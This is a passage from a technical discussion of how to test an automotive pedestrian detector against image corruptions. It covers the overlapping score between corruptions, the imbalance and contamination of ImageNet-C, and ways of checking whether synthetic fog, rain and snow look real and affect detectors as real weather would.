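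A severe degradation can also hide the effect of a milder one. In the table above, an impact and altered dynamic settings occur together only in test 9, which also has a high obstruction and a high level of scratching. If the detector fails in test 9, the obstruction is the obvious explanation, and nobody learns what the impact and the settings would have done on their own. The set nominally covers every pair, but it has not really tested this one. Engineers should therefore check that each important pair appears at least once without a severe degradation. This requires more tests, but 18 is few enough that doubling or tripling the number adds little work.

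### Causes on the list and effects in the image

Every kind of coverage in this section is a fraction whose denominator the engineer chooses. With 22 factors, 18 tests can cover 100% of pairs. If the engineer then remembers reflections and adds them as a 23rd factor, coverage drops below 100%, even though the detector and the tests are the same. A list can be complete only relative to the vocabulary used to write it. ISO 34503 provides terms for surroundings, the parameter diagram for camera faults, and the literature for image operations.

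The detector receives only pixel values, so its errors depend on what the image looks like, not on which of these causes produced it. A list of causes is therefore an indirect way to cover the image changes that lead to errors. A single cause, such as rain, can have several effects on the image, and a dark image can result from night, a tunnel, a short exposure or a failing sensor.

A reasonable reply to this objection is that if many causes lead to a few effects, an engineer can list the effects instead. A cause that nobody thought of will then do no harm as long as its effect is on the list. Suppose a new cleaning fluid, which nobody listed as a cause, leaves a film on the windscreen that lowers the contrast of the whole image. A detector that has passed tests at lower contrast will probably cope. The classification by Li, Chan and colleagues seems to support this reply, because it sorts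 30 noise factors by only four camera outputs.

The reply is right about many everyday degradations, but four outputs are too broad to serve as test categories. For example, "a change in pixel brightness and colour" describes any difference between two images of the same size, including thin fog, total darkness and a false pedestrian. Zendel and colleagues calculate that a small greyscale image, 640 by 480 pixels, can take about 10^739,811 different forms, so no engineer can test "pixel brightness" as a whole.

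Useful categories have to be narrower, such as lower contrast, blur of a certain width or a blocked region of a certain size, but then the list can again leave one out. Most of the familiar categories describe ways an image loses information. A ghost object adds false information, so a detector could pass every test for noise, blur, fog and darkness and still make the car brake for a pedestrian's reflection.

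Degradations that look the same to an engineer may affect the detector differently, as with the kinds of blur that Becker and colleagues distinguish. Before engineers use one corruption to represent several causes, they need evidence that those causes affect the detector in the same way. They could get it, for example, by grouping corruptions according to the errors they produce.

For the pedestrian detector, a defensible list would therefore draw on at least two sources that describe hazards in different terms, such as the ODD for the surroundings and a HAZOP for the camera. Items that appear in only one source deserve extra attention because the other method missed them. The engineers should also record every item they removed and why, so that if a car in service encounters a bad reflection, they can tell whether they had dismissed the hazard or never thought of it.

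## Letting a few corruptions stand for many

Because no list of degradations is complete, the coverage claim depends heavily on premise 2, that the tested corruptions can stand for the untested ones. Two corruptions are interchangeable as tests if robustness to one brings robustness to the other. Suppose training the pedestrian detector on synthetic fog also makes it better in synthetic rain, and vice versa. Its engineers might then test only one. They can measure this effect without judging whether fog and rain look alike.

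### The overlapping score

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, proposed a way to measure it. To compare corruptions c1 and c2, they train three copies of the same network with the same settings. The standard copy sees only clean images. For copy m1, half the images in each training batch have corruption c1, and for copy m2, half have c2. The robustness R of a copy m to a corruption c is:

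R(m, c) = accuracy of m on images with c ÷ accuracy of m on clean images

Two ratios then compare the copies:

G(1→2) = [R(m1, c2) − R(standard, c2)] ÷ [R(m2, c2) − R(standard, c2)]

G(2→1) = [R(m2, c1) − R(standard, c1)] ÷ [R(m1, c1) − R(standard, c1)]

The top line of G(1→2) is the robustness to c2 that a network gains by training on c1. The bottom line is what it gains by training on c2 itself. The ratio is therefore the share of the direct gain that carries over from the other corruption. G(2→1) is the same share in the opposite direction. The overlapping score is the average of the two, with any negative average set to zero:

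O(c1, c2) = max{0, ½ × [G(1→2) + G(2→1)]}

A corruption compared with itself scores 1. Here is an example with invented figures, in which every copy has a clean accuracy of 80%.

| Training images | Accuracy in motion blur | R | Accuracy in defocus blur | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 40% | 0.50 | 48% | 0.60 |
| Half with motion blur | 72% | 0.90 | 64% | 0.80 |
| Half with defocus blur | 56% | 0.70 | 72% | 0.90 |

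Training on motion blur raises robustness to defocus blur by 0.20, compared with 0.30 from training on defocus blur itself, a ratio of 0.67. Training on defocus blur raises robustness to motion blur by 0.20, compared with 0.40 from training on motion blur itself, a ratio of 0.50. The overlapping score is the average of the two ratios, 0.58.

Averaging can hide a difference between the two directions. If training on fog gave the full gain on rain but training on rain gave no gain on fog, the score would be 0.5, the same as if each gave half the gain on the other. An engineer who plans to train and test on fog and leave out rain needs only the fog-to-rain ratio, not the average. The ratios also become unreliable when the standard copy already performs well under a corruption, because the denominator is then close to zero.

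### Gaps and imbalance in ImageNet-C

Laugros and colleagues computed the overlap score for every pair of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, which took thirty trained models and two weeks on one graphics processor. Two network designs gave very similar results. The three kinds of noise overlapped strongly with one another. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage the fine texture of an image, also overlapped significantly.

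This overlap makes the benchmark unbalanced. Eight of its 15 corruptions (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) account for most of the overlap, so a network can improve its average considerably by getting better at one kind of damage. Laugros and colleagues checked this on four networks that other researchers had trained for robustness. The networks' corruption errors were 10 to 22 points lower than a standard network's on the eight overlapping corruptions, but only 5 to 10 points lower on the other seven.

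They also looked for corruptions that overlapped with none of the 15, and found two. One, "border", paints a strip of uniform brightness around the edge of the image. The other, "obstruction", covers a random square with a uniform patch. The table gives the corruption errors, where lower is better.

| Network | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
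| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

Three of the four robust networks did worse than the standard one on both new corruptions. DeepAugment did best on ImageNet-C and worst on obstruction. Hendrycks and Dietterich had hoped that progress on a long and varied list of corruptions would indicate a general gain in robustness, and these results are a clear counterexample. They are also relevant to driving, because a leaf or a lump of mud on the windscreen blocks part of the image much as the obstruction corruption does.

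### Six categories from forty corruptions

In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), the same three researchers used the score to sort 40 candidate corruptions into categories. They described each candidate by its list of 40 overlapping scores and grouped candidates with similar lists, using K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters. They increased the number of clusters until the average correlation between lists in the same cluster passed 0.5, which happened at six. Five of the clusters are easy to name:

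- spatial transformations
- blurs
- changes in lighting
- fine-grained artefacts, such as noise
- colour distortions.

The sixth is a mixture, which Laugros and colleagues think would have split up if they had started with more candidates.

They also checked the categories by measuring how much accuracy each of 21 image classifiers lost under each corruption. For each pair of corruptions, they calculated the correlation between these losses across the classifiers. The correlation averaged 0.67 for two corruptions in the same category and 0.10 for two in different categories.

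The correlation of 0.10 between categories means that a good result in one is almost no evidence about another. A detector that works under every kind of blur may still fail when the colours shift. The correlation of 0.67 within a category supports using one corruption to represent the others, but only roughly, because the losses under one corruption account for about 45% of the variance in the losses under another.

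A correlation also describes how models compare with each other, so it can be high even when every model does much worse on one test than on the other. If every detector finds exactly half as many people in rain as in fog, the correlation is perfect, but a detector that finds 80% of people in fog finds only 40% in rain. An engineer who replaces the rain test with the fog test therefore has to set a stricter pass mark for fog, and needs some results in rain to know how much stricter.

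Laugros and colleagues next asked whether the categories help in choosing a perturbation set. They generated 1,000 random sets for each of several designs, such as two categories with three corruptions each. They calculated how well the classifiers' average loss on each set correlated with their loss on five collections of unaltered but unusual images. For comparison, they did the same for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark that measures how often a classifier changes its prediction across a sequence of slightly altered images. They also selected one of their own sets, ImageNet-Syn2Nat, whose corruptions overlap little within each category.

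| Image collection | 2 categories, 3 each | 6 categories, 1 each | 6 categories, 3 each | ImageNet-Syn2Nat | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P (lower, higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong) | 0.667 | 0.701 | 0.729 | 0.726 | 0.561, 0.642 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 0.635 | 0.678 | 0.707 | 0.691 | 0.437, 0.565 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.651 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.713 | 0.511, 0.641 |
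| ObjectNet (unusual angles and backgrounds) | 0.695 | 0.757 | 0.796 | 0.814 | 0.807, 0.823 |
| ImageNet-V2 (a repeat of ImageNet's collection process) | 0.691 | 0.751 | 0.785 | 0.794 | 0.857, 0.920 |
| Mean | 0.668 | 0.716 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.650, 0.702 |

On ImageNet-A, the correlation is 0.667 with six corruptions from two categories. It rises to 0.701 with six corruptions from six categories, and to 0.729 with eighteen corruptions from six categories. So a little over half of the improvement comes from the variety of categories, and the rest from the larger number of corruptions.

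Balance between the categories matters too. Laugros and colleagues started with sets containing two corruptions from each of the six categories, then swapped corruptions to make some categories larger than others. The mean correlation fell from 0.740 for balanced sets to 0.680 for the most uneven ones.

The method does worse than both older benchmarks on ImageNet-V2, where ImageNet-Syn2Nat reaches 0.794 and the older two reach 0.857 and 0.920. Laugros and colleagues report this exception but don't explain it. It matters for driving because a car is more likely to encounter scenes like ImageNet-V2's ordinary photographs than sketches. None of the five collections was designed to test weather or dirty lenses, so the table provides little evidence about which corruptions would best predict results on a road.

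Their two papers also conflict on how many corruptions to include. The first suggests adding a corruption only if it overlaps with none already in the set, which would leave about one per category. In the second, using three corruptions per category instead of one raises the mean correlation from 0.716 to 0.748. The second result is the better guide for a safety test because corruptions in the same category are only partly interchangeable.

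### Shortening the list for an object detector

Hsiang and Chen (2024), in *Development of an Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification*, applied the overlapping score to object detection in a driving simulator. They started with nine corruptions: fog, rain, raindrops on the windscreen, and six patterns of faulty camera pixels. Their filtering method works as follows:

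1. Choose a threshold, such as 0.4.
2. For each corruption, count how many others overlap with it by at least that much.
3. Keep the corruption with the highest count, and remove those it overlaps with. If there is a tie, keep the one with the highest average overlap.
4. Repeat until no remaining pair reaches the threshold.

At a threshold of 0.4, three corruptions remained: fog, which also represented rain; one pattern of pixel faults, which also represented the other five patterns; and raindrops, which represented no other corruption. At a higher threshold (0.6 for city scenes and 0.5 for highways), a fourth corruption, faulty pixel columns, also remained.

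Training on the three representatives worked about as well as training on all nine types. On test images with all nine types, the city detector reached an average precision (a score that combines precision and recall) of 75.80 after training on three types and 75.06 after training on nine. For highways, Hsiang and Chen report 89.38 and 88.55. Training on three types took under five hours, compared with about 73 for all nine. The number of types explains only part of this reduction, because the three-type training set also used only the range of severities where the detector's accuracy fell fastest.

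Letting fog stand for rain requires care for several reasons. The simulated rain also reduced visibility to between 100 and 300 metres, so it may overlap with fog partly because it contains something like fog. Real rain also leaves drops on the glass, which needed their own test. The overlap scores depend on the scene as well, so a score measured on one type of road may not hold on another. Raindrops and faulty pixel columns overlapped by 0.38 on highways and not at all in the city.

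A threshold of 0.4 is also lenient. Suppose the pedestrian detector starts with a robustness of 0.50 in both fog and rain, and training on either condition would raise its robustness in that condition to 0.90. If 40% of the gain carries over, training on fog raises robustness to 0.90 in fog but only 0.66 in rain. A test in fog would badly overstate how well the trained detector copes with rain.

Even corruptions that represent others well don't replace tests of combinations. The city detector trained on three corruption types scored 75.24 on single corruptions but 54.67 on a test set with pairs of them, such as fog with raindrops. Some of this drop comes from severity, because the pairs used only the severities where the detector was most vulnerable. Training on pairs raised the score on the paired test set to 59.70.

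Hsiang and Chen also tested on 491 real photographs of fog, haze, mist and rainstorms. The city detector scored 45.77 after training on the three types, compared with 44.22 after training on clean images only. They give no result on these photographs for the detector trained on all nine types, so it is unclear whether training on three types instead of nine reduces performance in real weather.

Recent work suggests that few corruptions can be merged, at least for some tasks. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, compares how each of its corruptions ranks the models. Of 253 pairs of corruptions, only one has a correlation above 0.90, and seven more are between 0.80 and 0.90. The benchmark keeps all the corruptions anyway, because two corruptions can produce similar rankings while models fail for different reasons and need different fixes. This is a good reason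 for a team that wants to repair a detector to keep them all. A team that only needs evidence of a pass could drop one corruption from each of the eight pairs, but this would save little.

### Training on near copies of the test

Overlap between corruptions is also a problem because training on one corruption can improve results on another, which lets developers raise a test score without training on the corruptions in the test.

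In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes. They used various augmentations, which are random alterations to the training images, but left out motion blur. On motion-blurred test images, the classifiers trained with geometric augmentations still did much better than one trained on clean images, while those trained with colour augmentations did no better. This is probably because the training method overlaid shifted copies of an image on each other, which looks rather like blur.

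To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues needed a way to compare transformations instead of individual images. A trained network converts an image x into a list of numbers, called features, which they write as f̂(x). They describe a transformation t by the average change it makes to the features:

f(t) = mean over sample images x of [f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)]

Two transformations are close together in this feature space if they change the features in similar ways, even if they alter different pixels. The minimal sample distance between a training scheme and a test corruption is then:

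d = minimum over a in A of ‖f(a) − mean over c of f(c)‖

Here A is a large random sample of the scheme's augmentations (100,000 in the paper's experiments), and c runs over random versions of the test corruption. The double bars mean straight-line distance, so d is the distance from the average version of the corruption to the nearest augmentation in the sample.

They use the nearest augmentation rather than the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. In one experiment, they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur. Errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

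Mintun and colleagues then trained classifiers with 512 augmentation schemes, one for every subset of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the Spearman correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. Schemes closer to a corruption therefore usually led to fewer errors on it. The relationship was weak for brightness, perhaps because the features represent it poorly.

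If closeness explains much of the success on ImageNet-C, the same methods should do less well on unfamiliar corruptions. To test this, Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and chose the ten most unlike ImageNet-C in the feature space to form ImageNet-C-bar. They set its severities so that a network with ordinary training made about as many errors on it as on ImageNet-C. A higher error for another network therefore isn't simply due to a harder test. The table gives error rates in per cent.

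| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain over ordinary training, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
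| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every augmentation method lost part of its advantage on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian adds noise in square patches, and AugMix blends several altered copies of an image. The two were level on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its gain while AugMix kept more than half. Five other robust networks, which don't rely mainly on augmentation, showed no consistent loss. This supports the view that the augmentation methods did better on ImageNet-C because their training images resembled its corruptions more closely.

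The figures depend on which new corruptions are in the set. Removing two of the ten would have given AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. The distance measure also makes mistakes. It placed one of these two corruptions, a kind of noise, far from impulse noise, although Mintun and colleagues consider the two noises similar in concept.

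Excluding the exact test corruptions from training is therefore not enough. A good score still shows that the network copes with the corruptions in the test, but it overstates how well the network copes with corruptions less like those it trained on. The extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for checking don't solve this because, as Mintun and colleagues point out, they resemble the main 15. Researchers still use them as a check. *BIRD* (2025), which transfers robustness from one network to another, trains the first network on the main ImageNet-C corruptions and tests the second on the extra four. These four include speckle noise and Gaussian blur, although the first network has already trained on three other kinds of noise and four other kinds of blur.

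Mintun and colleagues recommend dividing the corruptions themselves into dissimilar groups for training, tuning and final testing. For the pedestrian detector, a separate team could choose the final group by its distance from everything used in training, and keep it secret from the developers. The safest training plan probably includes corruptions from every category, but then each test corruption closely resembles one used in training. To keep the test fair, the developers have to leave some kind of corruption out of training, which might make the car less safe.

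### Networks trained on images from the web

Developers can't keep training and test corruptions apart if they don't know what is in the training data. For *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues looked through LAION-400M, a huge collection of web images, and easily found pictures with noise, blur, weather and compression like those in ImageNet-C. A network trained on such a collection may do well on ImageNet-C because its training images had similar corruptions. *Uniformity First* (2025) tests a network trained on LAION-2B, a larger collection, on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar. Adding ImageNet-C-bar doesn't rule out this explanation, because Mintun and colleagues chose its corruptions to differ from those in ImageNet-C, not from those in billions of web images.

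Li, Klein and colleagues therefore designed six distortions too strange to be common on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. Most of the 58 vision models they tested did much worse on these than on ImageNet-C. This is only weak evidence that the distortions are unfamiliar, because the researchers had made the strongest level so hard that either people or a standard network could only guess. A comparison of image features is better evidence. LAION was about 70 from the new images and about 40 from ImageNet-C on a common measure of the distance between image collections.

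They also measured how much familiarity with the distortions can raise a score. One large network classified 24.6% of the sticker images correctly. After further training on the same six distortions, it classified 67.4% correctly, while its accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%.

These distortions are a reasonable test of whether a network can handle something new, but driving doesn't produce effects like the mosaic. The corruptions that matter for driving are realistic ones, and a network trained on web images has probably seen many of them. This also makes the overlapping score harder to use, because the score needs a standard copy of the network that has trained only on clean images. A copy that starts from web images has already learned from blurred and noisy ones, so it would be fairly robust from the start, with little gain left to measure. A team with such a detector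 could instead compare the results of many current detectors across corruptions, as Laugros and colleagues did with their 21 classifiers. It would have to repeat the measurements, because the published categories come from classifiers of 2021 or earlier.

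## How closely a synthetic corruption resembles the real condition

For premise 3 to hold, each corruption must resemble the real condition it stands for, at the severities that occur. Resemblance can mean several things. Synthetic fog, for example, can resemble real fog:

- in its physics, if the program works out how light or laser pulses travel through droplets
- in its image statistics, if the altered images have about the same brightness, colours or network features as photographs of real fog
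- to a judge, if people, or models that can describe images, accept the pictures as genuine
- in its effect, if the camera, lidar or detector responds as it does in real fog.

The coverage claim depends most on the effect, but measuring it requires recordings made in real fog, which engineers usually don't have. The other three are easier to check. Researchers often report one of them as evidence that a corruption is realistic, but a corruption can pass one check and fail another.

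### Fog and distance

Fog droplets scatter away some of the light travelling from an object to the camera. They also scatter daylight into the camera, which adds a grey veil. The usual model of both effects is Koschmieder's law:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d)

J is the brightness of a point in clear air and I is its brightness in fog. A is the brightness of the fog itself, and t is the share of the point's light that reaches the camera. This share falls as the distance d increases, and it falls faster in denser fog, which has a larger β.

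Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 5%. Solving exp(−β·d) = 0.05 for d gives a visibility of about 3/β. Fog is officially visibility below 1,000 metres, so β in fog is at least 0.003 per metre.

The equation also gives the loss of contrast. Two points at the same distance, such as a dark coat and the light wall behind it, receive the same veil, A·(1 − t). The veil cancels when we subtract one point's brightness from the other's, so the difference is multiplied by t. Suppose the visibility is 100 metres, so β is 0.03, and the coat and wall differ by 40 brightness levels in clear air, on a scale from 0 to 255. The last column gives the result of a cruder method that blends the whole image with 28% white, as COD10K-C does for fog at severity 3.

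| Distance | Contrast left in fog | Difference in fog | Difference under the white overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 74% | 30 levels | 29 levels |
| 20 m | 55% | 22 levels | 29 levels |
| 50 m | 22% | 9 levels | 29 levels |
| 80 m | 9% | 4 levels | 29 levels |

The overlay matches the fog at only one distance, about 11 metres, and is too easy a test for objects farther away. A heavier overlay would match at a greater distance but be too severe for nearby objects. The overlay imitates fog better when everything in the picture is about equally far away, which is more likely in a close photograph of an animal than in a street scene.

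### What the fog equation needs, and what it leaves out

The equation requires a distance for every pixel and a brightness for the fog. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) present Clear2Fog, a program that estimates both from ordinary driving images.

Of the two methods compared for estimating distance, the one that fills the gaps between lidar measurements was more accurate within lidar range, with 97% of its estimates within 25% of the measured distance. But lidar gets no return from the sky, and in one example this method placed the sky 40 to 50 metres away. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a sky at 45 metres would keep 26% of its contrast, so clouds would show through fog that should hide them.

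Clear2Fog instead uses Depth Pro, a network that estimates distance from a single photograph. Only 81% of its estimates were within 25% of the true distance, but in the same example it estimated that the sky was between 2,224 and 10,000 metres away. Fog hides everything at either distance, so the wide range doesn't matter.

Many programs set the brightness of the fog by sampling a bright, distant part of the image. On a clear day this is often blue sky, which produces blue fog. Real fog is close to neutral grey because its droplets are large enough to scatter all visible colours about equally. Mohamed and Huang measured more than 2,000 daytime photographs of real fog from two datasets and found that the red, green and blue values were nearly equal, although blue was slightly higher in one dataset. Clear2Fog therefore uses the same value for all three colours and keeps the brightness between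 0.637 and 0.856 on a scale from 0 to 1. These limits are the average brightnesses of the two datasets, so some real fog must be darker or brighter than any the program produces.

Even with the right distances and colour, the equation makes synthetic fog easier to see through than real fog. It treats the clear photograph as the scene, but the photograph already contains camera noise, and multiplying the image by t shrinks that noise along with the contrast. Suppose the noise is about 2 brightness levels. In clear air, the 40-level difference between coat and wall is 20 times the noise. At 80 metres in synthetic fog, the difference falls to 3.6 levels and the noise to 0.18, so the ratio is still 20. A real camera adds its noise after the light has passed through the fog, so the difference falls to 3.6 levels while the noise stays at about 2, and the ratio is less than 2.

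Rounding to whole brightness levels removes part of this advantage, but a detector could still find a person in the synthetic image whom it would miss in a real one. Engineers can correct for this by adding sensor noise after applying the fog.

Lidar needs a separate model because its light crosses the fog twice. With a visibility of 100 metres, about 30% of the light survives the round trip to an object 20 metres away, and less than 1% survives if the object is 80 metres away. The droplets also reflect some of the pulse back to the sensor. When this reflection is stronger than the one from the object, Clear2Fog replaces the object's point with a closer one in mid-air. Synthetic lidar fog can therefore hide a pedestrian or create a false obstacle, neither of which an overlay on a camera image would reveal.

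### The fog that people preferred

Mohamed and Huang then tested whether people find their fog realistic. They used Clear2Fog to add fog to 20 clear images from KITTI and paired each result with an image from Multifog KITTI, an older synthetic dataset based on the same equation. Visibility was matched within each pair and ranged from 20 to 80 metres across the set. Twenty-two people without expert knowledge chose the more realistic fog in every pair, and they preferred Clear2Fog in 92.95% of the 440 judgements. The participants saw no photographs of real fog, so the test compares the two synthetic fogs but does not measure how close either comes to real fog.

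Training on the preferred version of the synthetic fog did not produce measurably better detectors than training on the other version. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on each kind of synthetic fog, then on photographs of real fog, and tested them on other real photographs. The mean average precision was 0.279 when training began with Multifog KITTI and 0.272 when it began with Clear2Fog at mixed densities, a difference well within the variation between training runs. A detector trained only on the real photographs scored 0.255.

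They suggest that people judge the colour and consistency of the whole scene, while detectors mainly learn the features that distinguish objects. A blue tint may look wrong to a person without changing the outline of a car. This is plausible, but the images in the detector experiment differed in fewer ways than those the participants judged. Both sets of training images used distances from Depth Pro, so they differed only in the colour and brightness of the fog. The pairs that people judged also differed in how far away the sky appeared to be.

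In a later comparison with the original Multifog KITTI images, the older fog again scored slightly higher, at 0.267 against 0.261, but the Clear2Fog images came from a different driving dataset. Both experiments also used fog as training data, so they don't settle whether a more realistic fog gives a more accurate test. It might do so even if it trains a detector no better.

### Juries of people and models

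People take a long time to judge images, so some researchers have begun to use models as judges. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) took 40 clear daytime images from ACDC, a driving dataset that also has images taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. They used six programs to add each of these four conditions to every image. Two were rule-based libraries, which apply fixed operations such as adding noise or reducing contrast. Four were generative models that edit an image from a written instruction.

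The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are vision-language models (models that take both images and text as input). Each accepted or rejected every image. The table gives the share of judgements that were acceptances.

| Condition | Real photographs | Best generative model | Best rule-based library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.992 | 0.975 | 0.642 |
| Rain | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.19 or less |
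| Snow | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.19 or less |
| Night | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.158 |

The rule-based libraries did reasonably well only on fog, which mostly reduces contrast. A realistic snow image also needs snow lying on roofs and verges, and a night image needs lit street lamps and headlights. Many corruption benchmarks use similar operations, so their snow and darkness probably look artificial too.

The best synthetic snow had a slightly higher acceptance rate than real snow (0.925 against 0.917), but this doesn't mean that it is as realistic. With 40 images and three judges, the difference is a single judgement out of 120. The judges also answered different questions about the two groups. They saw each real photograph alone and decided only whether it showed realistic snow. They saw each synthetic image beside the original and also had to decide whether it preserved the scene. Ruck and colleagues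 add that real snow can be light or patchy, while an editing program may produce obvious snow every time. A judge who expects obvious snow will reject some real photographs and accept exaggerated synthetic images.

Averaging the three judges also hides a large disagreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 99.4% of the real photographs but only 43.8% of the synthetic images. It accepted 85.0% of the images from the best generative model, Qwen Image Edit Plus, while the other two judges accepted 99.7% of them. Gemini therefore detected a difference between the synthetic and real images that the other two largely missed, and that difference might also affect a perception model.

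The reasons for rejection matter as much as the rates. Of the judges' rejections of images from imgaug, a rule-based library, 97.5% were for unrealistic appearance alone. For OpenAI's generative model, 74% were only for changing the content of the scene. If an editing model adds convincing snow but paints over a pedestrian, the label still includes that person, and the test records a miss when the detector correctly reports no one there. For a safety test, this error is worse than artificial-looking snow because it makes the score wrong. An engineer who uses generative editing should have someone check every labelled object in the edited images.

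In another study, people rated photographs of real rain as more realistic than synthetic images. Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026), in *Rain Beyond Streaks*, built CascadeRS, a program that makes rain images. They asked 77 people to rate its images, those of three other programs, and photographs of real rain from 1 (not realistic) to 5 (very realistic). About 61% of the ratings for CascadeRS were 4 or 5, compared with about 60% for TPSeNCE, a generative program. People preferred CascadeRS more clearly when they ranked the programs directly. The researchers had discarded TPSeNCE images with misplaced puddles before the study, so its ratings are higher than its typical images would receive.

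CascadeRS shows how a picture can convince people without following the physics. It works in four steps:

1. It mirrors the scene in the road surface and blurs the reflection.
2. It adds puddles.
3. It adds fog that thickens with distance.
4. It draws rain streaks in ten layers, from near to far.

The program places the puddles on the ground in a random pattern. They look natural, but the program doesn't calculate where water would collect, so a puddle may lie on a raised part of the road. This probably matters little for a pedestrian detector, which needs to cope with reflections wherever they are. It would matter more for a system that has to avoid deep water.

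For that detector, the reflections are likely to matter more than the exact position of the puddles. Tijink and colleagues cite earlier work in which surface effects such as puddles harmed scene labelling more than rain streaks alone did. A program that draws perfect streaks but leaves the road dry would then omit the more harmful effects of rain.

### Comparing image statistics

Instead of asking a judge, engineers can calculate how far synthetic images are from real ones. Ruck and colleagues did this with features from CLIP and DINOv3, two networks trained on large image collections. For each condition, they took the features of real photographs and calculated their average and spread. They then measured how far each synthetic image lay from that average, in units that allow for the spread (the Mahalanobis distance). Finally, they subtracted the image's distance from the average of all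 four bad conditions together, to remove what the driving scenes have in common:

relative distance = distance to the target condition − distance to all four conditions combined

A lower value means the image is closer to real photographs of the target condition. Held-out real photographs had average distances of 0.2 to 3.2 with CLIP, while the synthetic images were much farther away.

| Program | Jury acceptance | Average CLIP distance |
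|---|---|---|
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | 0.948 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.902 | 57.8 |
| GPT-Image-1 (OpenAI) | 0.858 | 46.5 |
| Flux Kontext | 0.626 | 99.9 |
| imgaug | 0.263 | 201.5 |
| albumentations | 0.242 | 299.6 |

The generative models score better than the rule-based libraries on both measures, but the measures differ on which generative model is best and how close any of them comes to real images. The jury rated the best edits almost as good as photographs, while on the distance measure even the best program is more than ten times as far away as the real images.

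Part of this gap comes from how the researchers set up the comparison. The real photographs they set aside came from the same dataset as the reference photographs and showed real snow or fog. The synthetic images started as clear daytime scenes, whose streets, traffic and light can differ from those in the bad-weather photographs. Even perfectly realistic snow added to a summer street might still be far from the average of real winter scenes.

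The disagreement is greatest for night images. The jury accepted 95.8% of the night edits from the two best programs, but the distances were 65 to 110 times those of real photographs. Ruck and colleagues think CLIP and DINOv3 are highly sensitive to overall brightness and colour, and much less sensitive to whether the lamps and shadows are in sensible places. They therefore treat the large distances as a limitation of the measure.

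This is a reasonable explanation, but a detector is also a network, and it may react to the same differences in brightness and colour. If so, the distance measure would be a better guide than the jury to the effect on perception. Neither involves a detector, so the experiment can't show which is the better guide.

*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, the RoboBEV paper, uses a simpler statistic to check validity: a histogram of how many pixels have each brightness. The researchers applied their corruptions to clean images and compared the histograms with those of real degraded images from the same kind of sensor in the same places, which avoids differences due to cameras or streets. They report that the synthetic and real histograms follow similar trends, but give no numerical threshold for how similar they must be.

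The evidence for fog is also weaker because Foggy Cityscapes, which they include among the sources of real corruption, is synthetic. Other researchers made it by applying Koschmieder's law to clear images, so agreement with it shows only that two fog simulations give similar results. ACDC, another of their comparison datasets, does contain real fog.

More generally, a histogram ignores where the pixels are. Shuffling all the pixels in a photograph would leave the histogram the same, but nobody could find a pedestrian in the result. RoboBEV's own results show that the change in the histogram poorly predicts how much a corruption harms a detector. Motion blur changed the histogram least of all its corruptions, yet one detector, DETR3D, kept only 63% of its clean score under motion blur. It kept 95% under increased brightness and 93% in fog, although both changed the histogram more.

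A match between the synthetic and real histograms is weak evidence that a corruption is realistic. A mismatch is more useful because it can reveal a simple fault, such as fog that is far too bright. But a mismatch doesn't prove that the corruption is useless, since results on synthetic snow that looks wrong can still track results in real snow.

### Artificial rain on a test track

Test tracks with overhead sprinklers use real water that affects the actual sensors, instead of editing stored images. But the spray can still differ from rain, including in how much water falls. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements that the European project ROADVIEW made at two facilities, CARISSMA and PAVIN.

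| Facility | Setting, mm per hour | Measured, mm per hour |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 |
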